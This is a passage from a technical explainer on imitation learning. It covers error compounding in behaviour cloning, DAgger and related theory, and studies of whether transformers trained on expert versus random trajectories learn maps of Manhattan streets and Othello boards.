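To get the bound, start with the expert in control throughout, then let the learner control the first step, the first two steps and so on. Each extension changes one action. It raises the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that point, and then by at most $u$. After $T$ extensions the learner controls everything, so

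$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon'.$$

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon'=0.001$, the bound is 1 lost step if the expert needs ten steps to repair any mistake. If every mistake is trivial to repair, $u$ is 1 and the bound falls to 0.1. On a cliff path, $u$ can be as large as 100 because even the expert can't recover a car that has gone over the edge, and this brings the bound back to 10.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies has an error close to $\epsilon_N$ on the states it visits itself. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner achieves over all the states visited in the $N$ rounds. The result assumes a well-behaved loss function and unlimited data in each round. If no available policy can imitate the expert both in the lane and on the verge, $\epsilon_N$ will be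 large and the guarantee will be weak.

DAgger also requires an expert to be available to label the states, and it requires running a policy in the environment while that policy still performs poorly. Each run shows what the learner's own actions led to, but DAgger stores only the state and the expert's label.

### How cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty

For more than a decade, theorists took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, challenges this view. The paper studies cloning with the log loss, the same penalty that language models use in next-token prediction. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$, that the set contains the expert's policy and that the expert is deterministic. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward in an episode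 and $n$ the number of recorded episodes. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $T$ doesn't appear in this formula. With $2^{100}$ candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 6% of $R$, whether an episode lasts 50 steps or 5,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ is as large as $T$, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

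The older bound, $T^2\epsilon$, remains true, but the possible size of $\epsilon$ after training changes. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of 100 steps each. A policy with randomly scattered errors at a rate of 0.1% would disagree with the expert about 100 times in these recordings, so the learner would choose a policy that fits better. A policy with scattered errors could fit the recordings without a mismatch only if the errors were far rarer, at around one in 100,000 steps. Even if the learner never recovered from such an error, it would lose only about 0.05 steps per episode on average.

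A policy's higher error rate could go undetected if all its mistakes fell in one rare kind of episode. If it gets every step wrong in one episode out of 1,000, its error rate is again 0.1%, but it loses only 0.1 steps on average. A learner can lose 4.9 steps on average only if its mistakes are common and scattered, which makes them easy to spot in the recordings. The proof makes this precise by using the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a trajectory, instead of the average disagreement per step.

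Several assumptions are necessary for this result:

- **The set of policies must contain the expert's.** If the best available policy still has some error per step, the horizon can multiply that error again. The paper also gives a result without this penalty, but it requires a stricter kind of approximation to the expert.
- **The complexity of the set must not grow with the horizon.** A network that uses the same parameters at every step can meet this condition. With a separate policy for each step, there is more to learn in longer tasks and the quadratic growth returns. Interactive methods can help in that case.
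- **The expert must be deterministic.** For an expert that acts partly at random, the error generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed again grows with the square of the horizon, even for interactive methods.

Under the same assumptions, the paper proves that no interactive method can improve on the cloning bound for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Interaction can still help in some cases. One of the paper's examples has a state that reveals which of two policies the expert is following. The expert never goes there, so the recordings don't include it, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. A learner that deliberately visits the state can identify the expert's policy almost immediately.

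The experiments mostly agree with the theory. When a simulated walking figure learned from an expert, the gap between its reward and the expert's was about the same for horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game *BeamRider*, the gap shrank slightly as the horizon grew. It widened slightly in a simple car-racing task, and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute both increases to the expert's policy becoming more complex in longer tasks. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, did rise with the horizon in both tasks, and much more steeply for the brackets.

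However, the researchers gave each imitator the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the imitator could represent the expert's policy. There is no such guarantee when a robot learns from a person. The person may also be reacting to something the robot's camera can't capture.

### When the learner can't represent the expert

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that even if interaction doesn't reliably reduce the effect of the horizon, it lets a learner succeed without being able to represent the expert's policy.

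Suppose an expert walking home passes each tree on the left or the right according to a complicated habit. A model that clones the expert has to learn this habit, even though both sides lead home equally well. The expert's value function gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a given state and then following the expert. It is simpler than the habit here because it only has to assign the same value to both sides of each tree.

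Viano and colleagues propose an interactive method called OVI, which needs a set of functions that contains this value function. The learner never observes rewards, so it can't identify the correct one. OVI therefore looks for a policy whose actions score about as well as the expert's according to every function in the set. It learns one time step at a time, so the distribution of states at each step is already fixed when the learner chooses its actions there. OVI then queries the expert about those states.

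The paper also proves that a fixed set of expert recordings isn't enough for this. Without stronger assumptions, the amount of data must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. A learner that matches only the expert's reward may pass the trees on the other side and reach places the expert never visited. This does no harm if the learner can ask the expert there, but otherwise it faces the usual covariate shift.

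In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the expert a network 64 units wide and made the learner's network progressively narrower. They compared methods that learned from ten expert recordings with methods that had ten rounds of queries. OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. In the theoretical guarantee, however, halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the bound on the number of queries by about 16.

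### Steering angles are harder to copy than chess moves

A chess program can copy an expert's move exactly, but a robot copying a steering angle of 2 degrees will almost always be slightly off, producing 2.001, for example. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. This can happen even when the environment is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast both with the expert in control and with no control.

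Their proof uses two environments that produce identical expert recordings, much like the fork with the footpath and the pit. The state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target is zero for both. With one choice of constants, the first environment is

$$x_1'=1.2x_1+0.3x_2+u_1,\qquad x_2'=-0.3x_1+0.6x_2+u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the controls. If nobody touches them, this system settles down. A positive $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ below zero, and the negative $x_2$ then pulls $x_1$ back. In the second environment, $x_1$ is multiplied by $-0.95$ at each step instead of 1.2, and it no longer affects $x_2$.

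In both environments the expert sets $u_1$ to cancel the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. A learner that copies this response also removes the pull that stabilised the first environment, so it needs to add a correction $ax_1$, giving $u_1=ax_1-0.3x_2$. The expert uses $a=-1.2$ in the first environment and $a=0.95$ in the second. But $x_1$ is zero in every recording that could reveal the difference, so the learner can't tell which value is right.

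With a correction of $a$, each step multiplies the learner's $x_1$ by $1.2+a$ in one environment and by $-0.95+a$ in the other. The best compromise is $a=-0.125$, which makes the two factors 1.075 and $-1.075$. An error therefore grows by 7.5% per step in either environment, and an initial error of 0.001 passes 1 within 100 steps. The initial error comes from another region of the construction, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

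The full theorem covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state and are either deterministic or have the same random noise in every state. In the worst case, the error in use over $T$ steps is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on expert data, until it reaches a ceiling. For 100 steps, that factor is about 130. This holds for every method that learns only from expert data and returns such a policy, including offline reinforcement learning. If the environment can be unstable without control, the error can double at every step in the worst case, whatever kind of policy is used.

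Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a version of the difficult stable system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. Over long enough runs, even random control signals did better than the learned policies, because the system settles unless something interferes with it systematically. Policies that planned several actions at once and carried them out without checking the state between them avoided the exponential growth of errors.

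In a simpler system where the recordings leave one sign unknown, a policy with a memory can also recover from its errors. It takes one action, infers the sign from how the state changes, and applies the right correction from then on.

### Why the two results are compatible

The log-loss theorem depends on the learner reproducing the expert's actions exactly in most episodes. This is possible with chess moves or tokens, but with continuous actions a learner can keep getting closer to the expert without ever matching it. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with a limited slope from $n$ exact samples. The typical error can be about $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match on a new input is zero. The learner then departs from the expert at the first step of every episode, so a theorem about the chance of any departure gives no useful bound.

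Rounding the steering angle to the nearest tenth of a degree makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces an error that can also grow exponentially.

Continuous actions don't always make errors compound. The walking figure in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* has continuous controls, and its performance didn't get worse as the horizon grew. The exponential result shows that errors grow that fast in some systems, but not that they do in most robots.

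Exponential growth also requires gaps in the expert data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough, even in an environment that is unstable without control. The states at each step after the first must have a smooth probability density, so they can't all lie on one line as they did in the example. The expert must also be able to stabilise the system, the expert's and learner's policies must both be smooth, and the learner's error on the expert data must already be small. When the learner acts on its own, its error is then at most the training error times a factor proportional to the horizon, plus a small term for states at the edge of the covered region.

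In the two-number example, spread-out data would include some states where $x_1$ is slightly above or below zero. The expert's responses in those states would show whether $a$ should be $-1.2$ or 0.95. The expert can be just as skilled as before, since small random disturbances can produce the spread while the expert corrects them. This is the theoretical case for adding noise to demonstrations.

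### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A learner can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of its input. Pomerleau found an early example with a driving network on a dirt road that had a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined its internal features and found only weak detectors for the road. The network had mostly been steering by the ditch.

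In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) study a more troublesome version, in which the expert's own action causes the misleading feature. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. A network might therefore learn to brake when the light is on and give little weight to the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never start braking.

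A policy that always repeats the previous action can look accurate. If a driver presses or releases the brake once in every 50 frames, the policy is right 98% of the time. But it is wrong on every frame where the driver's action changes, and those frames matter most.

To test for this problem, de Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the previous action as an extra input in a car-on-a-hill task, a simulated hopping robot and several Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a number on the screen. With this input, the policies predicted the expert's actions better but performed worse on the tasks. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then chose a subset by asking the expert or by trying the policy out in the environment.

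Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the drop in performance is another form of covariate shift, which feedback between actions and inputs makes worse. The previous action predicts the next one well while the expert is driving, but not once the learner's own actions feed back into its input, because one failure to brake then makes the learner less likely to brake at the next step.

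The paper's theory suggests that plain cloning should work if the set of policies contains the expert's and there is enough data. If the set doesn't contain it but the recordings include, even if rarely, every state the learner will reach, the theory suggests using a simulator to find which recorded states deserve more weight in training. This coverage condition limits the same kind of ratio as the concentrability coefficient. If the learner reaches states that the recordings omit, it needs further help from the expert. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning gave excellent results on standard benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to reveal the problem.

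The two accounts describe the same problem with the brake light but lead to different fixes. Removing the previous action from the input stops the network from copying it, but a driver may need some memory of recent events to judge speed. Changing the mix of training states keeps that information but requires a simulator or an expert. The log-loss theorem partly supports Spencer and colleagues' view because it shows that cloning can do well without causal analysis when the learner can represent the expert and has enough data. It doesn't show how often real tasks meet those conditions.

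### Not knowing the action and not knowing the consequence

A learner in an unfamiliar state may lack two separate pieces of information: what the expert would do there and how the environment would respond to the learner's actions. If a car has two wheels on a wet grass verge, an instructor can tell the learner to ease off the accelerator and steer gently back. The learner can follow this advice without knowing that hard braking would cause a skid. DAgger and ALVINN's shifted images provide this kind of help.

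A simulator of wet grass shows that braking causes a skid, but not what the expert would do. The learner could still use it to find a way back to the lane, where it knows how the expert drives. Knowledge of the environment can therefore make up for some missing demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if a learner knew how its system responds, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, which would prevent its errors from growing exponentially.

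It's harder to fill gaps in the learner's knowledge of the environment with more instructions from the expert. If the instructor always gives the same advice when the car is on the verge, the learner can become very good at returning to the lane but still be unable to predict what would happen if it braked.

Task performance alone doesn't show why a cloned policy fails after a detour. The policy may misrepresent its new position, or it may represent the position correctly but have no training in how to act there. If it recovers, it may have learned only the right correction, without an accurate representation of its environment. The same uncertainty arises when a coding agent drifts off course during a long task. To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to test what a model represents or predicts about its environment separately from how well it acts.

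## Street maps learned from shortest routes and from random walks

A street map suits this kind of test because researchers have the true map for comparison and can write any route as a short list of turns. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Some models learned from efficient routes, like those an expert driver would take, and others from random walks.

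### The routes and the models

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each linking one intersection to the next. A typical intersection has two exits. A route in the training data is a line of text with the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions (N, E, SW and so on) and an end marker. The text doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a model can work out the taxi's position only by combining the origin with the turns so far.

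For the first dataset, Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 and computed the shortest route between them, which gave 2.9 million routes. For the second, they lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, in 50 different ways and recomputed the shortest routes each time, which gave 31 million noisy shortest paths. The third dataset has 91 million random walks. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes random exits until it reaches a preset length, and the place where it stops becomes its destination.

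The shortest paths contain more information about the map than the walker's recordings did about the fork. They run along each street more than 11,000 times on average, although unpopular streets may appear rarely or never. They are narrow in their choice of action, because the taxi almost always takes the same turn for a given intersection and destination. A learner that combined what it learned across destinations could in principle assemble most of the map, so we can't use the fork proof to predict what a transformer will learn here.

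The researchers trained a model with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion on each dataset, then kept whichever did better on held-out routes. They kept the smaller model for the shortest paths and the larger one for the other two datasets. Given a new origin-destination pair, the three selected models produced a legal route 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

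### Four tests of what the models learned

The next-token test checks whether the model's top-ranked turn is legal. At a corner with exits to the north and east, "north" and "east" both pass and "west" fails. A program can do well on such a test with very little information about its environment. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with columns 1,000 disks high, on which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

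The position probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the model's last layer. After a route that goes two blocks north, for example, it should predict the corner two blocks north of the origin.

Sequence compression compares two routes that lead to the same place. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both are now at the same corner with the same destination, so the same continuations are legal for both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair passed only if the model also accepted all 30 after the second route, meaning that it gave every turn a probability above 1%.

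Sequence distinction compares two routes that lead to different places. Suppose "east, east, north" is legal from corner A, but the street running east from corner B ends after one block. A model with the right map should accept this continuation after a route to A and reject it after a route to B. Let $D$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B, and let $M$ be the set that the model accepts after the route to A but not after the route to B. Then

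$$\text{distinction recall}=\frac{|D\cap M|}{|D|}.$$

Distinction precision is the share of continuations separating the two corners in the model that also separate them on the real map.

| Training data | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
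| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The trained models score almost the same on the first two tests, but distinction recall is five times as high for the model trained on random walks as for the one trained on shortest paths. But even the random-walk model fails half of the compression trials. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its failures appear further along the continuations.

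### Why a good imitator can have low recall

Part of the gap in recall may come from the scoring rule. If the destination lies to the north, a driver taking the shortest route goes north even if there is also an exit to the east. A model that copies this driver perfectly gives "east" a probability near zero, and the test then counts the eastern street as missing. So a model could contain a perfect map and still have low recall, because it is trained to predict the driver's choices. The random walker takes every exit, so a model of that walker has to give probability to all the legal exits to predict the next turn.

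We can partly check this with Vafa and colleagues' results for other thresholds. If the shortest-path model gave legal but wasteful turns a small probability and illegal turns a much smaller one, a lower threshold would separate the two. Lowering it from 1% to one in 10,000 raised recall only from 0.18 to 0.29, and lowering it further to one in a million made no difference. This suggests that the model confuses legal and illegal turns, but it isn't conclusive, since the model might give both probabilities below even the lowest threshold.

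### Detours

To imitate road closures, Vafa and colleagues let each model generate a route but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. Random detours used any legal turn, while adversarial detours used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The destination always remained reachable. This test is fairer to the shortest-path model, which needs to produce only one good turn at a time and is not penalized for giving wasteful turns a low probability.

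The table shows the fraction of routes that were valid at each detour rate.

| Detours | Training data | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
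| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A typical shortest path has about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1%, roughly a third of routes include a forced turn. About a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed at that rate, which suggests that one forced turn usually made a route fail.

This is covariate shift again, since no shortest path in the training data continues after a wrong turn. The failures alone don't show whether the model had lost track of the taxi's position.

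### Reading positions from the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same models. For each intersection, they averaged a model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave a direction in activation space that represents the intersection. To infer the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. They counted an intersection as decoded if this method gave the right answer on at least 90% of held-out visits.

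To test whether a model uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They picked two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. The edit worked if the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. Across 200 such scenes, the random-walk model chose that move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers inserted the directions of random intersections and never when they left the activations alone.

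In a third test, the researchers looked for the streets in the models' activations. For each of the eight compass directions, they trained a linear probe to predict from the current activations which intersection a move in that direction would lead to. They tested the probes at intersections held out from the probes' training. The large random-walk model in the table is from Vafa and colleagues, and the small one is from a later study.

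| Model | Intersections decoded | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection predicted | Goal compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° |

The first column understates how well position can be read from the shortest-path model's activations. In a separate experiment, a trained linear probe identified the position correctly 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the method based on averages. The activations therefore contain the position, but in a less regular form. At left-out intersections, probes identified the current position correctly 50.3% of the time for the shortest-path model and 33.2% for the noisy one, but more than 99% for the random-walk models. The trained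 probe's directions also worked less well than the averages for teleporting the shortest-path model, so the probe's higher accuracy doesn't show that the model uses those directions to choose turns.

The last column of the table concerns what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the activations that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They let the model drive for up to 12 moves, overwriting the compass with a false bearing of their choice at each move, and measured the angle between its overall heading and that bearing. Chance would give an error of 90°. All the models followed the false bearing fairly well, including the two trained on efficient routes.

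In the large random-walk model, removing the compass left at least 99.5% of moves legal. But for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, it cut the share of rides that reached the goal from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect. The model's compass is therefore largely separate from its knowledge of which streets exist. An expert's efficient routes can teach a model which way to head while giving it only a poor representation of the streets.

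### How a model with a good map takes impossible turns

If the random-walk model represents the streets so well, something else must explain its poor compression score and the strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and reconstructed a street map from them, adding a false street only where a route included a turn that didn't exist. This map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggested that the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

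Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, and most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. The overlap is harmless while the signal for the true intersection is strong, but when that signal weakens, another intersection's direction can become the most active. The model may then choose a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Many of these errors have no effect, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions. The model can then recover the true position from its record of recent ones.

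The signal weakens most on rides unlike those in training. The random pairs were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Because the model imitates a random walker, it can wander for a long time and still be far from its destination. Situations in which the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go were 0.1% of those in held-out random walks. On routes between the random pairs, they were 5.4% of situations but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

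Beckmann and colleagues then tried to keep the model from getting lost. After every move, they added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the model's activations.

| Test of the large random-walk model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between random pairs that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

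The improvements support this explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Either the correction was too crude or losing track of the position isn't the only problem.

They also traced the compression failures to the continuations. In 146 pairs of routes, they could identify the shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from a few blocks away to more than 60 moves away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model represented the two routes as ending in different places.

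A high compression score can also mislead, because a poor model can pass the test by accepting the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in training, another random-walk model scored 0.40 on compression although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

The comparison with random relabelling doesn't rule out their explanation. A model that is no longer tracking the taxi's position correctly makes errors that depend on where the taxi is and how far it has travelled, and it may keep making them. Randomly relabelled turns have no such pattern, so two sets of routes with the same error rate can produce very different maps.

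### What "incoherent" refers to

Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model can generate every legal route and no illegal ones. The random-walk model fails by this definition, whatever its activations contain, and that matters to anyone relying on it for directions. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the model represents and whether it uses those representations. By that standard, the model has most of the map but is weak at keeping track of the taxi. I think the second account better explains the errors, because it predicts which edits will reduce them.

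The dispute is mainly about the random-walk model. Both groups found that the models trained on efficient routes did far worse than that model, whether they measured the output or the activations. Better evidence about the random-walk model has, if anything, made the difference between the datasets look larger.

### Separating variety from quantity and size

The contrast has several possible causes. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa points to variety in the training data, explaining a similar result for the board game Othello by noting that random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid. But the random walks were also the largest dataset, and the shortest-path model was the smallest of the three. Beckmann and colleagues list the training budgets, which help separate these causes. The size of the small random-walk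 model is estimated from its depth and width.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in dataset | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | 0.12 billion | not reported |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 1.68 billion | 8.39 billion |
| Random walks, large | 1.5 billion | 4.74 billion | 4.74 billion |
| Random walks, small | about 87 million | 4.74 billion | 28.4 billion |

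Model size can't explain the result. The small random-walk model is about as large as the shortest-path model, but it decodes 99.7% of intersections, while the shortest-path model decodes 12.7%. The noisy-path model has the same architecture as the large random-walk model and processed nearly twice as many tokens, yet it decodes only 17.1%. Its dataset could still explain that gap, because it made five passes over about a third as many distinct tokens.

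In the same paper, Beckmann and colleagues trained a small random-walk model from scratch, using 256 sequences of 256 tokens per update. After 10,000 updates, the model had processed about 0.66 billion tokens, less than half of the noisy-path dataset, and already decoded 71.1% of intersections. After 30,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens, it decoded 95.1%. The two models differ in architecture and batch size, but a shortage of data is not a plausible reason for the noisy-path model's 17.1%.

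The case is weaker for the original shortest paths. After 1,500 updates, the random-walk model had processed about 0.1 billion tokens, slightly less than the shortest-path dataset contains, and it decoded only 8.8% of intersections. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the shortest-path model had trained on its data repeatedly. A fair comparison would train the same network on 2.9 million random walks for the same number of passes, and none of these studies includes one.

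The random walks start evenly across all intersections, whereas the efficient routes start and end where taxi passengers did. The random-walk model may have benefited from this more even coverage as well as from the greater range of turns. Training a model on shortest paths between evenly spread pairs of intersections would help separate the two effects.

### Retraining with other methods

Longer training and different objectives have not much improved the shortest-path model. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network on the shortest paths for 30 passes. It scored 0.21 on distinction recall and 0.11 on compression, and 69% of its routes remained valid at a detour rate of 1%, all close to the original results. Training the network to predict four or eight turns ahead left recall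 between 0.18 and 0.20. Their own method, which also trains the network to predict its later activations, reached at most 0.21 on recall and 73% on detours.

Some of the original random-walk model's fragility came from short training and from the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving after one pass through the random walks, so they trained smaller networks for six passes. With 75% random detours, the ordinary next-token version (the small random-walk model in the tables above) produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the original. A version that also learned to predict its own next activations reached 95%.

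The evidence on compression is less clear. Teoh and colleagues report a score of 0.65 for their ordinary model, well above the original 0.50, but Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on both models and got 0.52 for each.

### A comparison with equal model sizes

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, come closer to a matched design, but in a much smaller world. They gave every network 124 million parameters and one million training examples. Each example used a four-by-four grid with new random names for its 16 squares, so the networks had to work out the map from the text of that example instead of memorising one city.

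One network learned to predict random walks of 120 steps, including the name of the square each move led to. Another received a walk that visited every square once and learned to produce the shortest path between two of them. The random-walk network reached 98.3% accuracy at predicting the next step on larger, five-by-five grids. The shortest-path network was perfect on the task it had trained for, but it found only 3.6% of paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the other, and it failed completely when the walk it received had a different length.

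The researchers also erased the activations for earlier moves at different layers of each network. The random-walk network could still complete a loop when they did this at the eighth of its 12 layers or later, which suggests that it had already combined the moves into a position. The shortest-path network depended on the earlier moves at every layer. When the researchers trained it further with random walks as the introductory text, it handled new grids better, solving 42.2% of problems on five-by-five grids, but it still depended on the earlier moves at every layer.

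The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, even though both networks had the same number of examples and parameters. The random-walk examples were much longer, and the shortest-path network went through its data more times. The random-walk network also had to predict where each move led, while the shortest-path network was scored only on its route and never on the walk that revealed the map. The shortest-path network may have learned the grid less well because it wasn't trained to predict the results of moves, as much as because its routes were efficient.

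## Board-game models trained on expert play and on random play

Board games allow the same comparison as the street map. The rules are exact, so a short program can list the legal moves in any position, generate any number of random games, and check every move a model makes. As with the taxi routes, a model trained on game transcripts has to work out the position from the moves alone. Expert games also show only a small part of what the rules allow, since a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves and an expert would seriously consider only a few.

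### Illegal moves and bad moves

Expert transcripts omit two kinds of move: those that the rules forbid, and those that the rules allow but that lose. Next-move training pushes both down in the same way. Suppose a network gives each move $b$ a score $z_b$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. If the expert played move $a$ in position $s$, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of any other move is

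$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b}=\pi_\theta(b\mid s),\qquad b\neq a.$$

A training example lowers the score of each move that wasn't played by an amount that depends only on that move's current probability. If the network gives 2% to moving a rook diagonally and 2% to a move that leaves the queen where a pawn can take it, the example lowers both scores equally, although only the rook move is illegal.

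A random player's games show the difference between a legal blunder and an illegal move. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, one of which gives away the queen. A random player makes that move about 3% of the time and never moves a rook diagonally, so an accurate model has to assign a probability of about 3% to the queen move and zero to the diagonal rook move. If an expert makes the same blunder once in 10,000 times, the correct probability is 0.01%, which is hard to tell from zero.

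Expert games contain indirect evidence about which bad moves are legal. A queen move that loses in one position can win in another, so experts sometimes play it, but they never move a rook diagonally. Because a network uses the same parameters in every position, it could learn how the queen moves from the good queen moves and infer that the bad ones are legal too.

### The first Othello comparison

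In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out the colour of a disc requires knowing the earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer separately on about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they kept for validation, and on 20 million games of random legal moves. They checked whether each model's top-ranked move was legal at each step of held-out games. They also trained nonlinear probes (small two-layer networks) to read whether each square was black, white or empty.

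| Model | Illegal top-ranked moves | Lowest probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The championship model had learned a good deal about the board, but far less than the random-game model.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random data, which cut a quarter of the possible games. The error rate on the full range of games rose only to 0.02%. The remaining games still included random moves in a huge variety of positions, and some boards from the missing games can also arise from other openings. The gap did little harm because the same rules apply to the missing games.

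The researchers also made saliency maps, which show how much each square contributes to a predicted move. For each square, they edited the activations to change the disc that the probe read there, and measured how the move's probability changed. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too. An expert's choice depends on much more of the position than a move's legality does, so the extra squares don't show that the championship model had a worse picture of the board.

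### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied their street-map tests to the same two Othello models. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, which tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that reach the same position, and the random-game model scored 0.98. On distinction recall, which measures how well a model separates different positions, the championship model scored 0.27 and the random-game model scored 1.00.

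These scores are unfair to the championship model in two ways. As on the street map, the 1% threshold counts against a model that correctly gives poor choices a low probability. The test positions also came from simulated random games, which resemble only the other model's training data.

Detours, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's choices with random legal moves, avoid the first problem. The table shows the share of games with detours in which the model made no illegal move.

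| Moves replaced | Championship model | Random-game model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

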